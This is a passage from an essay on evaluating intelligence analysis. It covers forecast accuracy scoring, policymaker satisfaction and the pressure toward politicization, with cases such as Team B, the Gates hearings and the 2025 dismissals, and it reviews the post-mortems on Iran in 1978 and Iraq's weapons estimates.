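- If the 45 per cent refers to naval judgments, and the 56 per cent does too, the two figures add up to roughly 100. Nearly all of the naval office's apparent failures could then have been judgments too unclear to test, and its analysts may have needed a good editor more than better forecasting skills.

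The grading labels that van Gelder lists suggest that "unclear" refers to wording. If so, the 45 per cent figure weakens the case for judging analysis by accuracy less than it seems to, because an agency can teach its analysts to name the event and the date.

A grader can also try to score vague forecasts as written, and *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* describes a method for doing so. But whenever a grader has to decide what "could" meant, the score depends partly on the grader, as Mandel argued about the readers in Stastny and Lehner's study.

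More precise wording can also change the question. An analyst who believes a government is losing control of the south might write instead that it will lose at least two provincial capitals by June. The new version is easy to score, but the government could lose the countryside while keeping every capital.

### Combining small questions

That analyst could ask about tax collection, desertions and road closures as well as provincial capitals. Tetlock and Gardner recommend such clusters of questions in *Superforecasting*. Whether North Korea tests a rocket is some evidence of where the conflict in Korea is heading, though not conclusive, and the answers to many such questions might together provide a good deal of evidence.

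For example, in Karsava, the invented country with the unpaid army, the question of whether the president is losing the army's loyalty is too vague to score. An analyst puts the chance that he is at 20 per cent and looks for a sign that anyone could check, such as the army chief missing the national day parade. She thinks the chief is 60 per cent likely to miss it if the president is losing the army and 20 per cent likely to if he is not. She therefore forecasts a 28 per cent chance that the chief will miss the parade (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2).

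If he does miss it, her estimate of the chance that the president is losing the army should rise from 20 to 43 per cent, by Bayes' theorem. Three independent signs of the same strength would raise it to 87 per cent.

Another analyst thinks attendance at the parade has nothing to do with loyalty. He also gives a 28 per cent chance that the army chief will miss it, but because the chief is old and often ill. The two analysts will get the same Brier score whatever happens. Yet if the chief stays at home, the first analyst will more than double her estimate of the danger to the president, and the second will not change his. The score measures how well they predicted the chief's attendance, but the minister reading their reports needs to know which of them is right about what his absence would mean.

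The Canadian study and the tournament showed that people can forecast the answers to small questions well, but did not test whether those answers reveal much about larger questions. For coups, an agency could check some of the links between the two by comparing how army chiefs behaved before past coups with how they behaved in quiet years. It could not do that for the collapse of a superpower, which has happened too rarely.

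The Soviet collapse shows why these connections can matter. Critics blame the CIA for failing to predict it. Riehle reports the analysts' defence that they had accurately described the weakening economy, the growing unrest and the forces pulling the republics apart. They thought it unfair to expect them to foresee Mikhail Gorbachev announcing the end on television on 25 December 1991. An exact date was too much to ask, but a policymaker could have accepted all three of their smaller judgments and still not known whether to expect the Soviet Union to last another five years. To help with that question, the analysts also had to estimate how much those trends raised the odds of a collapse.

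Clusters are probably most useful when analysts disagree about the large question and each writes down beforehand what they expect to see. The results can then show whose expectations were more accurate, even if nobody settles the original argument.

### From one year to ten

Many important questions also concern events years away. Defenders of accuracy can reply that people who forecast well over a few months will probably forecast better than others over a decade. This is plausible, but the comparison in Tetlock and Mellers gives it little support.

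The Canadian analysts and the best tournament teams had similar Brier scores on forecasts that mostly looked less than a year ahead. The experts in Tetlock's earlier research did much worse, especially when they forecast five or more years ahead. The longer time range may explain this gap, but so may other differences between the groups. Tetlock had promised his experts anonymity, and the earlier results were worst among people who held strong theories and did not feel accountable for their judgments. The Canadian analysts had to defend their forecasts to their managers. To separate the effect of time from these differences, researchers would need the same people to make both short-range and long-range forecasts under the same conditions.

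Small errors in short-term forecasts can also become large ones over longer periods. Suppose a friendly government has a 3 per cent chance of falling each year, and an analyst puts it at 5 per cent. Her error adds only 0.0004 to her expected Brier score, and a grader would need roughly 800 such forecasts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. But if the annual chance stays constant, the true risk over ten years is 26 per cent, while her estimate implies 40 per cent. That error adds about 0.02 to her expected score, nearly fifty times as much. An official could therefore learn very little from her excellent record on one-year forecasts about whether to trust her on a ten-year alliance.

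Some long-range forecasts are fairly safe. Riehle notes that populations change slowly and that analysts have good figures for them. Someone estimating how many 20-year-olds Russia will have in 2040 can start by counting the children already alive. Forecasts are riskier when they depend on decisions nobody has made yet.

One of the National Intelligence Council's long-range forecasts, published in 2000, described what the world would look like in 2015. Pavgi (2014) reviewed it in *What the Intelligence Community Thought Would Happen in 2015*, where he asked whether anyone can predict chaos and answered "sort of". A few dozen dated forecasts with probabilities would have allowed a more exact answer. Even then, the council would have waited fifteen years for the results, and many of the authors would have moved on before they could learn from them.

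## Policymaker satisfaction and the pull toward politicization

It can take fifteen years to learn whether a forecast was right, but an agency can quickly and cheaply ask its readers whether the paper helped them. However, these readers are officials who often already have an opinion on the subject, and the analysts usually know what it is.

### How agencies find out what readers think

The CIA's first method was to compile quarterly lists of the estimates used in National Security Council papers, which did not involve asking anyone. The agency continued the lists into the 1960s. In one entry, it credited a July 1958 estimate on American satellites with helping to shape that August's policy paper on outer space, and in this case the dates are at least consistent with the claim.

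Later methods rely on feedback from readers. Feedback forms ask whether a product was timely, met the reader's needs and contributed to a decision. The officer who delivers the President's Daily Brief, a daily summary of the most important intelligence, also takes the president's questions and comments back to the analysts. Defense intelligence officers, the Pentagon's senior specialists, interview decision-makers once a year. Riehle reports that officials can sometimes name a paper that helped, but more often speak in general terms because no single paper stands out. Officials are most likely to comment when they are dissatisfied, so analysts hear more about their failures than their successes.

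ODNI's grading group also surveys officials across the policy agencies each year about the objectivity, timeliness, accuracy, usefulness and sourcing of what they read. In 2015 the ratings were generally positive, though they varied more on sourcing. But only 15 per cent of respondents had seen anything from the Office of Naval Intelligence, so any rating of its papers came from that small group. The office writes largely for the Navy, so the low figure may reflect a specialised audience more than poor work.

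There is still a good case for asking policymakers, because only they know which decision they were facing, what they already believed, and whether the paper reached them in time. Outsiders usually see the policy and not the intelligence behind it. When Libya agreed to give up its weapons of mass destruction, for example, the public saw a success for diplomacy, but six months of intensive intelligence work had come first.

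This argument is strongest for questions of fact, such as whether the official read the paper before she decided. It is weaker when the agency asks her how good the analysis was. She often doesn't know what is true either, so she has to judge the analyst partly by whether his conclusions seem right to her.

### Why a sincere reader prefers agreement

Suppose a policymaker thinks it 80 per cent likely that a foreign government is arming rebels in a neighbouring country. She asks an analyst who she thinks is equally likely to be good (right 90 per cent of the time) or poor (right 60 per cent). She does not want to be flattered.

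Suppose a policymaker's claim has an 80 per cent chance of being true, and the analyst assessing it is equally likely to be good (right 90 per cent of the time) or poor (right 60 per cent of the time). A good analyst will agree with her 74 per cent of the time. This is 0.8 × 0.9, for when the claim is true and he is right, plus 0.2 × 0.1, for when it is false and he is wrong. A poor analyst will agree 56 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). If the analyst's report agrees with her, the chance that he is good rises from 50 per cent to 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.56), or 57 per cent. If it disagrees, the chance falls to 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.44), or 37 per cent.

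She has made no mistake. If she has good grounds for her 80 per cent, poor analysts will disagree with her more often. How far she marks down a dissenter depends on how sure she is. If she had thought the claim 50 per cent likely, she would have learned nothing about the analyst from the report, but at 95 per cent the chance that a dissenter is a good analyst would fall to 25 per cent. An overconfident policymaker will therefore sincerely judge dissenters too harshly.

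Her rating can also be lower for a report with more decision value. A report that supports the claim raises her belief in it from 80 to 92 per cent, and one that contradicts the claim lowers her belief to 57. If she would impose sanctions at anything above 70 per cent, only the contradicting report can change what she does, but it also makes her think less of the analyst.

The table covers an analyst whose evidence points against the claim and who wants her to think well of him. It shows the average probability she will give to his being a good analyst, assuming she takes his report as honest and he also started at 80 per cent.

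| | Nobody learns the truth | Truth comes out, and he knows he is good | Truth comes out, and he is unsure of his ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| He disagrees honestly | 37% | 48% | 37% |
| He pretends to agree | 57% | 32% | 43% |

Analysts are most tempted to pretend to agree with policymakers on questions that nobody can score, because if the truth never comes out, even a good analyst does better by pretending. If the truth does come out, a good analyst who knows his own ability does better by being honest, while one who is unsure of himself still gains a little by agreeing. A record of accuracy therefore removes the temptation for the analysts an agency most wants to keep, but not for everyone.

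If every analyst gave in and agreed with the policymaker whatever the evidence, their reports would be worthless to her. Once she realised this, analysts could no longer impress her by agreeing.

### The economics of yes men

Economists have studied a similar problem in companies. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that workers have a reason to conform when their supervisors judge them subjectively. In the model, as Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains it, a boss wants to know a number and has a rough estimate of it. An employee can work to get a better estimate, but nobody will learn the true figure. To make sure the employee works, the boss can only reward him for coming close to the boss's own estimate. The employee then has a reason to find out what the boss thinks, which is wasted effort from the boss's point of view.

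In this model, workers are rewarded for reporting estimates close to the boss's, whereas the policymaker in the example is judging ability. Both the boss and the policymaker want the truth, but both give their subordinates a reason to shade it. Prendergast also found that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. That is a reasonable argument for giving analysts secure jobs and salaries that do not depend on pleasing readers.

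Overcoming Bias objects that the boss in this model should hide his opinion until the work is done, but real bosses with yes men usually announce theirs. One suggested reason is that bosses have bosses too, and look bad if their staff disagree with them. Presidents can hardly hide their opinions, because they have to defend their policies in public. An agency can do a little better by assigning each paper a reviewer who does not know the reader's views.

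Other economists doubt that conformity is inevitable. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that a well-designed contract can get the worker both to make an effort and to report truthfully. A government would probably find this hard to apply, since a president can have analysts removed but does not write their contracts. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, find that a subordinate may also defy his superior to look talented when only he knows how good his information is, so dissent does not prove honesty.

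### What counts as politicization

An analyst can be pulled toward politicization without being threatened, although the word usually suggests something that crude. People in Washington also apply it to almost any quarrel over a paper. Davis defines it more narrowly in *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, where an assessment is politicized if its author deliberately distorts facts or judgments to support or oppose a policy, or if conspicuously poor tradecraft has a similar effect. By this definition, an analyst who dislikes the president can politicize a paper as easily as one who wants to please him.

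Davis thought analysts too often made the charge of politicization when they had merely lost control of a paper's main conclusion, and he warned them against raising false alarms. Policymakers may change the question, ask to see the evidence again and request another paper. He also pointed out that analysts and policymakers treat odds differently. When an analyst calls something unlikely, she usually means odds of about three to one against, and is ready to move on. An official with a policy to advance may think a one-in-four chance well worth pursuing. They have different thresholds for action, and neither is necessarily distorting anything.

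But his evidence also shows how officials can misuse a demand for rigour. When shown reliable evidence that an initiative was failing, one official replied that the evidence would not win a murder conviction in an American court. William Casey, who ran the CIA under President Reagan, told analysts that absence of evidence of a Soviet role in terrorism was not evidence of absence. An official who demands courtroom proof of bad news but only plausibility for claims that suit him can go on defending almost any position.

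In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner argues that leaders press intelligence agencies for a particular answer when they have publicly committed themselves to a policy and face domestic opponents strong enough to threaten it. They then need the agencies' apparent agreement to win the argument at home. When either condition is missing, leaders usually ignore intelligence they dislike. In 1964 Kent's office doubted that the loss of South Vietnam would bring down its neighbours one after another, and President Johnson ignored the assessment. By 1967 he was defending the war against growing opposition, and the CIA gave in to pressure to accept the military's lower count of enemy forces.

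The Yugoslavia estimate fits this theory. The White House publicly favoured a united Yugoslavia in 1990, but few American voters cared, so officials had no need to change what the analysts had written.

### Team B and the Gates hearings

Rovner also applies his theory to the Team B episode of 1976. President Ford was defending détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow, against Ronald Reagan, who was challenging him for the Republican nomination. Ford's board of outside intelligence advisers had been pressing for an independent check on the annual estimate of Soviet strategic forces. George H. W. Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, agreed to let outsiders study the same secret evidence as the government's analysts.

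The best-known Team B panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet aims. It argued that the estimates concentrated on counting weapons and assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did. The panel concluded that Moscow was seeking superiority and believed it could fight and win a nuclear war. That year's official estimate was more pessimistic than earlier ones, although participants disagreed about how much Team B had influenced the change.

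The request for a second look was legitimate by Davis's standard, and the complaint about the analysts' assumptions was reasonable. The choice of panel was much less defensible, because the organisers deliberately picked people who already took a darker view of Soviet intentions than the agencies did. Little could therefore be learned about the evidence from the panel's disagreement with the estimates. Some of its reasoning was also poor. The panel found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, yet suggested that Moscow might already have deployed one. It also expected about 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by early 1984, but there were fewer than half that number.

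The accusations in the 1991 Gates hearings were mostly about a manager inside the CIA. President Bush had nominated Robert Gates to run the agency, and several former colleagues told the Senate that Gates had slanted analysis in the 1980s to suit Casey's view of the Soviet Union. They included Melvin Goodman, a former Soviet analyst, and Harold Ford, the author of *Estimative Intelligence*. A much-discussed example was a 1985 paper that made the case for Soviet involvement in the shooting of Pope John Paul II and gave little space to the evidence against it. Gates denied slanting anything, and other colleagues, including Doug MacEachin, defended him. The Senate confirmed him 64 to 31.

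Gates had wanted analysts to work close to policymakers, but his hearings are not very good evidence for or against that closeness. Analysts can't always tell whether a manager sent back a draft because it was weak or because he wanted a particular answer, and the vote did not settle which had been true of Gates.

He then set up a task force on politicization, and in 1992 he told the CIA's analysts what it had found. More than half of those who answered its survey said that people forced papers to fit a senior manager's supposed view often enough to cause concern. Most of their complaints were about pressure from inside the agency, and relatively few were about policymakers. This is close to Prendergast's model, in which subordinates try to please their supervisor. A survey of policymakers would have missed this internal pressure, because they cannot tell when a manager has removed an unwelcome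 judgment before a paper reaches them.

### The dismissals of 2025

In the second Trump administration, the conflict was much more open. On 26 February 2025, the intelligence agencies completed an assessment of the links between Venezuela's government and the criminal gang Tren de Aragua. President Trump then invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport alleged members, on the grounds that the government was behind the gang's activities in the United States. After the press reported that the assessment contradicted him, Joe Kent, chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, asked the National Intelligence Council for a new assessment.

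According to CSIS's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request*, he wanted it to reflect "basic common sense". On 3 April he wrote to a group of intelligence officials that "some rewriting" was needed "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and the president. Savage, Barnes and Haberman, who published the wording in the New York Times, report that he also asked for more analytic work. The council finished its new memo on 7 April and still found that Venezuela's government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States.

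The government released the memo in early May in response to a public records request. On 13 May, Gabbard removed the council's acting chairman, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, who each had more than 25 years of experience. Klepper (2025), in *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump’s daily brief*, reports that her office said it had fired them because they opposed Trump, but gave no examples. The office described the move as part of ending "the weaponization and politicization of the intelligence community". Officials told the Washington Examiner that whistleblowers had accused Collins of "deliberately undermining" the president's agenda (*Gabbard purges ‘Biden holdovers’ on National Intelligence Council*, Colorado Politics, 2025).

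The public evidence suggests that the administration, not the analysts, was politicizing intelligence, although distorting analysis to obstruct a president would also be politicization. Asking analysts to recheck an assessment is normal, and Davis would have told them to take the request seriously, but a request made because the result embarrasses the president is not a complaint about tradecraft. The case also fits Rovner's theory well, since Trump had committed himself in public and was defending the deportations in court. The firings could have an innocent explanation, because new administrations often replace senior officials. But Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that without evidence to justify the firings, employees could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president.

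The second case is less clear. In June 2025 American aircraft struck three Iranian nuclear sites. The DIA made a preliminary assessment, with limited confidence, that the strikes had done less damage than Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth claimed. On 22 August Hegseth fired the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. The Washington Examiner's *Hegseth fires director of Defense Intelligence Agency* reports that a senior defence official gave no reason, while Newser's *Hegseth Fires Top Pentagon Intelligence Official* (2025) says officials cited a "loss of confidence".

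Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the administration was treating intelligence as "a loyalty test". He may be right, but the firing came two months after the assessment, and Military Times' *Hegseth fires head of Defense Intelligence Agency* (2025) reports that Hegseth fired two admirals at about the same time. One ran the Navy Reserve and the other was a special forces officer, so not every dismissal was about intelligence. Analysts still had to guess at the reason, and their safest course was to avoid angering the president.

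### What happened afterwards

Two former officials and one current official told Reuters that some analysts now avoid writing assessments that conflict with the White House's views, according to The Straits Times' *'Little lily pads'*. They did not say which subjects the analysts avoid. Three anonymous accounts cannot show how common this is, and it would be hard to measure because nobody keeps a list of papers that analysts decided not to write. Policymakers might even report higher satisfaction in surveys, since they would see fewer papers they disliked.

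Curlee writes that in the summer of 2026 the White House went further, declassifying selected raw reports to back claims of election interference that the agencies' finished analysis would not support. She is a critic of the administration, which she says fired her from the National Security Council staff for being transgender. Still, an official who can publish the raw reports he likes has less need to press analysts to change their conclusions.

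The National Intelligence Council also lost influence. Gabbard moved it from the CIA's buildings to her own, and her officials said bringing it directly under ODNI would guard against politicization. The CIA had been the main author of the council's assessments but stopped co-writing them during 2025. Intelligence Online's *Intel chief Tulsi Gabbard seeks fresh momentum from World Cup* (2026) reports that the council's next chairman, whose views were close to Gabbard's, stepped down too, leaving it without a leader for the second time in less than a year.

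Reuters's sources said that the council had slowed and that none of its assessments since the CIA's withdrawal had focused on the war in Iran. That is hard to reconcile with the Washington Post's account of a council assessment before the strikes on Iran's regime, unless the sources meant only papers about the war after it began. ODNI replied that output was close to "historic trendlines".

Gabbard resigned in June 2026. Lillis, Holmes and colleagues (2026) report in *Trump's new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil* that her temporary successor, the housing executive Bill Pulte, cut more staff. His critics had feared he would use secret intelligence against the president's enemies, but they report that he did not. On 28 July the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Jay Clayton, a former federal prosecutor, as her permanent successor. Clayton has resumed briefing Congress on election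 threats, and one official told Reuters that Clayton values the council, which Gabbard had not used. A version of the Reuters story posted on Drudge Retort, *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, adds that the CIA has started co-writing some of the council's assessments again. The DIA has had a permanent director, Lieutenant General James Adams, since February 2026.

### The cost of staying away

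Several reviews in the 1990s warned analysts against avoiding policymakers, even though these cases might seem a reason to do so. Davis's *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* summarises five of them. A Council on Foreign Relations task force called irrelevance "arguably" a bigger problem than politicization. A commission set up by Congress under former Defense Secretary Harold Brown agreed, and found that officials with a personal briefer or a CIA analyst on their staff were generally satisfied, while many others felt badly served.

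These reviews were less independent than they look. Two former officials, Richard Kerr and Morton Abramowitz, sat on both the Council's task force and another of the five panels. The Brown commission also approvingly quoted a witness, Davis, who said that an analyst in no danger of being politicized was "probably not doing his job". All five reports came out between 1996 and 1998, when the agencies had lost their main adversary and few people in Washington were paying them much attention.

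Their argument is sound but incomplete, because some of the remedies depend on the policymaker wanting an honest answer. The Council's task force thought that competing analyses would protect against politicization on controversial subjects, but Team B was a competing analysis and did not prevent it. The Brown commission relied on analysts' commitment to the "unvarnished truth" and on reviewers who did not all know a particular reader's biases. These safeguards help against an analyst's unconscious wish to agree with the reader, but they help much less when the president has announced the answer on television, because every reviewer then knows it too.

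## Post-mortems from Iran in 1978 to Iraq's weapons

After a serious failure, governments usually order a post-mortem to find out why the estimate went wrong, which neither a reader's rating nor a Brier score can show. Reviewers collect the reports that reached the analysts, work out what the analysts inferred from them, and compare those inferences with what the analysts told policymakers. The reviewers then ask whether the same evidence would have supported a better judgment.

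That last question is hard, and inquiries have often been better at collecting documents than at answering it. Four official investigations in the five years after Pearl Harbor failed to settle the basic questions. Jervis (2006), in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures*, thinks the real progress came from Roberta Wohlstetter's unofficial study, published in 1962. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, wrote most of the CIA's post-mortem on its analysis of Iran before the 1979 revolution, and later reviewed the inquiries into the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons.

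### What the CIA believed about the Shah

In the autumn of 1978 Robert Bowie, who headed the CIA's analysts, told Congress that the unrest in Iran seemed to be diminishing. A few weeks later serious new riots broke out, and the Shah installed a military government. On 11 November President Carter wrote to his senior advisers complaining about the quality of intelligence. According to *Policy Perception and Misperception*, the White House was implying that intelligence, not policy, was at fault. Bowie separately asked Jervis, then a consultant to the agency, to find out how its analysts had gone wrong.

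The result was a secret study, Devlin and Jervis's *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis* (1979). John Devlin was a CIA analyst close to retirement. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, says Jervis was the main author of the 186-page study.

For his post-mortem on Iran, described in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), Jervis read the cables that the American embassy, the consulates and the CIA's station in Tehran sent between mid-1977, when minor protests began, and early November 1978, when Washington became alarmed. He compared them with the CIA analysts' papers and interviewed the analysts and their managers. They remembered well what they had thought but often misdated it, even for events three or four months earlier. A reviewer who relied on interviews alone could easily have credited someone with seeing the danger in July when he had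 seen it in October.

Bowie told Jervis to concentrate on how the analysts had interpreted what little information they had. Only two political and two economic analysts at the CIA worked on Iran, and the two pairs rarely discussed the country with each other. Almost no American official in Iran spoke good Persian. Iran's secret police knew a great deal about the protests but did not share it. Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the revolution, was reaching Iranians through cassette tapes. The CIA's lead analyst told the Tehran station where in the bazaar it might find the tapes, but headquarters received only one.

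Jervis found four main errors. The analysts thought the Shah was decisive, although the CIA's own papers from the 1950s and 1960s had described a more hesitant man. They underestimated religion. Stansfield Turner, the Director of Central Intelligence, later admitted that the agency had not forecast that a 78-year-old cleric would unite the opposition (quoted by Takeyh). They also missed how many Iranians saw the Shah as an American puppet, because everyone in Washington knew he was not. Finally, they relied on the expectations that the Shah would use force if the protests became dangerous and that the opposition would split, and events could hardly disprove either one.

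The analysts' expectation that the Shah would use force if the protests became dangerous did the most harm. When he held back, they took his restraint as a sign that the protests were not yet dangerous. They could learn that he would not act only from a crisis severe enough to threaten the regime, and by then a warning would be of little use. Their belief that the opposition would split was also hard to disprove in time, since an opposition that was united in August might still divide in September.

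The two expectations also conflicted. A crackdown would probably unite the opposition, while waiting for a split would give the protests time to grow. The American embassy was urging the Shah to continue his political reforms and use as little force as possible. The analysts never pointed out that their government was discouraging the response they expected. Their rules did not allow them to comment on American policy, and when Jervis asked them about the contradiction, they said they had not noticed it.

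Devlin and Jervis blamed much of this on what the CIA asked its analysts to write. Most of the analysts' papers were short accounts of the latest events, and none in this period was mainly about whether the regime could fall. The study recommended that analysts set out alternative explanations with the evidence for each, make explicit predictions, and review one another's reasoning.

### How much better analysis would have helped

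Devlin and Jervis doubted that the CIA, even with better methods, could have recognised the danger much before September 1978, given its analysts' beliefs and information. Journalists and other governments had done little better. An intelligence summary of November 1977 described the Shah as being in good health, with an excellent chance of ruling into the next decade, but French doctors were secretly treating him for cancer. Jervis suspects that the illness helps explain the Shah's restraint, because a crackdown would have strengthened the army, and the Shah doubted that his son could control it.

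Jervis thinks the United States had almost no effective options left in Iran by November 1978. The Shah could no longer have arranged a compromise, and a military coup would probably have failed. Even a perfect warning that month would therefore have had little decision value. A warning in the spring or summer, when officials had more choices, might have been more useful. Jervis regrets that they held no full discussion then, but he doubts they would have agreed on a policy because they disagreed so deeply about Iran.

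Jervis found no evidence that analysts had bent their judgments to support American policy, though he could not rule out a subtle influence. The CIA's reviewers of the study suspected that policy had mattered more than he allowed. One of them, the former ambassador William Leonhart, also objected that the study blamed managers without showing what any of them had done, and Jervis later conceded this point.

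### The October 2002 estimate

On Iraq, analysts made the opposite mistake and saw a danger that was not there. In October 2002 the American agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, which they had written in a few weeks at the insistence of Congress. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research dissented on the nuclear programme, but only by saying that the evidence was insufficient. After the invasion of March 2003, American inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear weapons programme.

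Much of the nuclear case rested on aluminium tubes that Iraq was secretly importing. The CIA's lead analyst concluded that they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, and his superiors put this in the President's Daily Brief before other agencies had studied the evidence. The Energy Department's experts disagreed, but the army's specialists said the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. Iraq was in fact using them for rockets, copying an Italian model that the army's specialists had overlooked. The Energy Department nevertheless agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and nobody asked how it had reached that conclusion without the tubes. George Tenet, then Director of Central Intelligence, did not learn of the dispute until the agencies were writing the estimate.

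The case that Iraq had biological weapons depended heavily on Curveball, the informant who described mobile weapons laboratories. German intelligence allowed the Americans only one meeting with him, so American analysts worked from American summaries of German summaries. The CIA's operations branch, which had the most experience in spotting fabricators, began to check him only in late 2002. The branch also described some of its other sources differently from one report to the next, so analysts thought they had more independent sources than they did.

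The agencies knew they were seeing less than a full weapons programme, and attributed the gap to Iraqi deception. This was reasonable at first, because Iraq had hidden a great deal from inspectors in the 1990s. But Jervis found that the analysts treated deception as a fact instead of testing it, and never asked what they would expect to see if Iraq had nothing to hide.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose analysts think it 90 per cent likely that Iraq has active programmes. A search would find nothing half the time if the programmes existed, and every time if they did not. One failed search should lower the estimate to 82 per cent, and a second, if independent of the first, to 69. But if the analysts assume that Iraq can hide everything, a failed search is equally likely whether or not the programmes exist, so their estimate stays at 90 per cent however many searches fail. Similarly,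 the Shah's restraint in Iran could not count against the belief that he was in control.

Jervis thinks the analysts failed mainly because the wrong answer was so plausible. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons before, had good reasons to want more, and was risking his own overthrow by obstructing inspectors. The truth was much stranger. He apparently wanted to keep Iran uncertain about his weapons and did not regard the United States as his main enemy. His scientists could not account for some anthrax because they had dumped it near one of his palaces and were afraid to tell him.

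Jervis therefore concludes that better tradecraft would have lowered the agencies' confidence without reversing their conclusion. He says the evidence was good enough to find against Saddam in a civil suit, but not to convict him in a criminal trial. He also thinks the analysts should have told readers how much of the case rested on Saddam's past behaviour and how little on direct evidence.

This seems right for October 2002, but less clearly right for March 2003. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November and found no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, even at a site that the Americans considered a key biological weapons facility. With the invented figures, four independent failed searches would lower the estimate to 36 per cent. Real searches are not fully independent, because a government that can hide things from one inspection can probably hide them from the next. The inspectors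 also had time to follow up only about half of Britain's leads. Still, if analysts had been willing to count the inspectors' results, they might eventually have reversed the conclusion as well as weakening it.

### Three inquiries, three standards

In its July 2004 report, the Senate Intelligence Committee judged the estimate on tradecraft, in particular on whether the evidence supported it. The committee traced the key judgments back to the underlying reports and found most of the judgments overstated or unsupported.

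Jervis has two objections. First, he thinks the committee nearly always treated an inference as reasonable if it had turned out to be correct, so it was really judging accuracy. He finds it implausible that it would have written the same report if inspectors had found the weapons. Second, the committee criticised conclusions for resting on analysts' judgment and not directly on the reports. But analysts are supposed to draw inferences, which requires background knowledge. Before the war, Colin Powell, then secretary of state, played the UN an intercepted Iraqi order to remove traces of forbidden weapons. Nobody would have taken the same order from Canada's army as proof of a secret arsenal.

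The British review, led by the former civil servant Lord Butler, appeared a week after the Senate's. It also used tradecraft as its standard, but paid more attention to how faithfully intelligence was conveyed to its readers. Butler's committee found that the Joint Intelligence Committee had generally reported the underlying material correctly, but that the government's public dossier had left out warnings about the limits of that material. The dossier also claimed that Iraq could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes, without explaining that this referred to short-range battlefield weapons. A smaller problem Butler's committee noticed was that officials thought "likely" and "probable" meant slightly different things, while the analysts used them interchangeably.

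The American presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, reported in March 2005. It first assessed the agencies' accuracy, calling them "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons, and then looked for the causes in how they had collected, analysed and shared information. One of its main criticisms was that nobody had considered that Saddam might have ended his programmes. Jervis agrees that this was a serious failure, but he points out that opponents of the war had not proposed a convincing alternative either.

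None of the three inquiries judged the analysis by its decision value, that is, by whether a better estimate would have led to a better decision. Jervis tries to, and doubts that any honest reading of the evidence would have stopped President Bush from going to war. *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, supports this with a timeline showing that the public campaign for war had started before the agencies wrote the estimate, and that neither Bush nor his national security adviser read all of it at the time.

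But Jervis thinks that many Democrats, Labour members of Parliament and Powell himself might not have supported the war had they known the truth about the weapons. A less confident estimate would not have told them the truth, but it might have led some of them to withhold their support. A senator who would vote for war only if the chance of active programmes was above 75 per cent would have voted for it at 90 per cent but not at 69. An estimate can therefore gain decision value by becoming less certain, even if its main conclusion is still wrong.

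### How each inquiry treated political pressure

The Senate committee reported finding no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgments about weapons, though several Democrats on the committee thought it had not looked hard enough. Its method was limited because it depended largely on analysts admitting that they had given in to pressure. When a committee staff member said they could not find any such analysts, Richard Kerr, who had led an internal CIA review, replied, "Maybe they are wiser than to come talk to you." The committee postponed the question of how the administration had used the intelligence in public.

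Butler's committee found no sign that policy had pulled the Joint Intelligence Committee's judgments in a particular direction. Silberman and Robb's commission reported that no analyst said he had changed a judgment because of pressure, but it described a climate that discouraged doubt. According to Jervis, the commission claimed that some sceptics had lost their assignments on Iraq, but it gave few details.

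Jervis relies more on comparisons than on testimony. Even the intelligence services of countries that opposed the war believed that Iraq had active weapons programmes. The American agencies also resisted strong pressure to say that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda, and warned that the aftermath of an invasion would be difficult. If they had been willing to please the White House about weapons, one might expect them to have done the same on these questions.

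These comparisons count against the idea that pressure produced the conclusion, but less strongly than the number of countries suggests, because the services shared information. Curveball, for example, was a German source. In his 2006 article, Jervis quotes Jacques Chirac, the French president, as saying that intelligence services tend to "intoxicate each other". Pressure could also have affected the agencies' confidence without changing their conclusion, and Jervis accepts that it encouraged too much certainty. He thinks the best evidence of politicization is that neither American nor British agencies reassessed their judgments when the UN inspectors found no such weapons. He suspects that by then analysts understood that war was coming and that their governments would not welcome second thoughts.

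### Knowing how the story ends

Everyone who reviewed the Iraq estimate knew it was wrong, and that knowledge makes the estimate hard to judge fairly. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments in which people read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, but gave different groups different endings. People who had heard an ending thought it was more likely, given the description, than people who had heard none. This happened even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

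People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various events were. Afterwards, if students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

Richards Heuer, the CIA officer who developed the analysis of competing hypotheses, applied this research to intelligence. He concluded that analysts overestimate how good their past judgments were, that policymakers underestimate how much they learned from a report, and that people who conduct post-mortems think events were easier to foresee than they were. He reported that warning people about the bias does little to reduce it.

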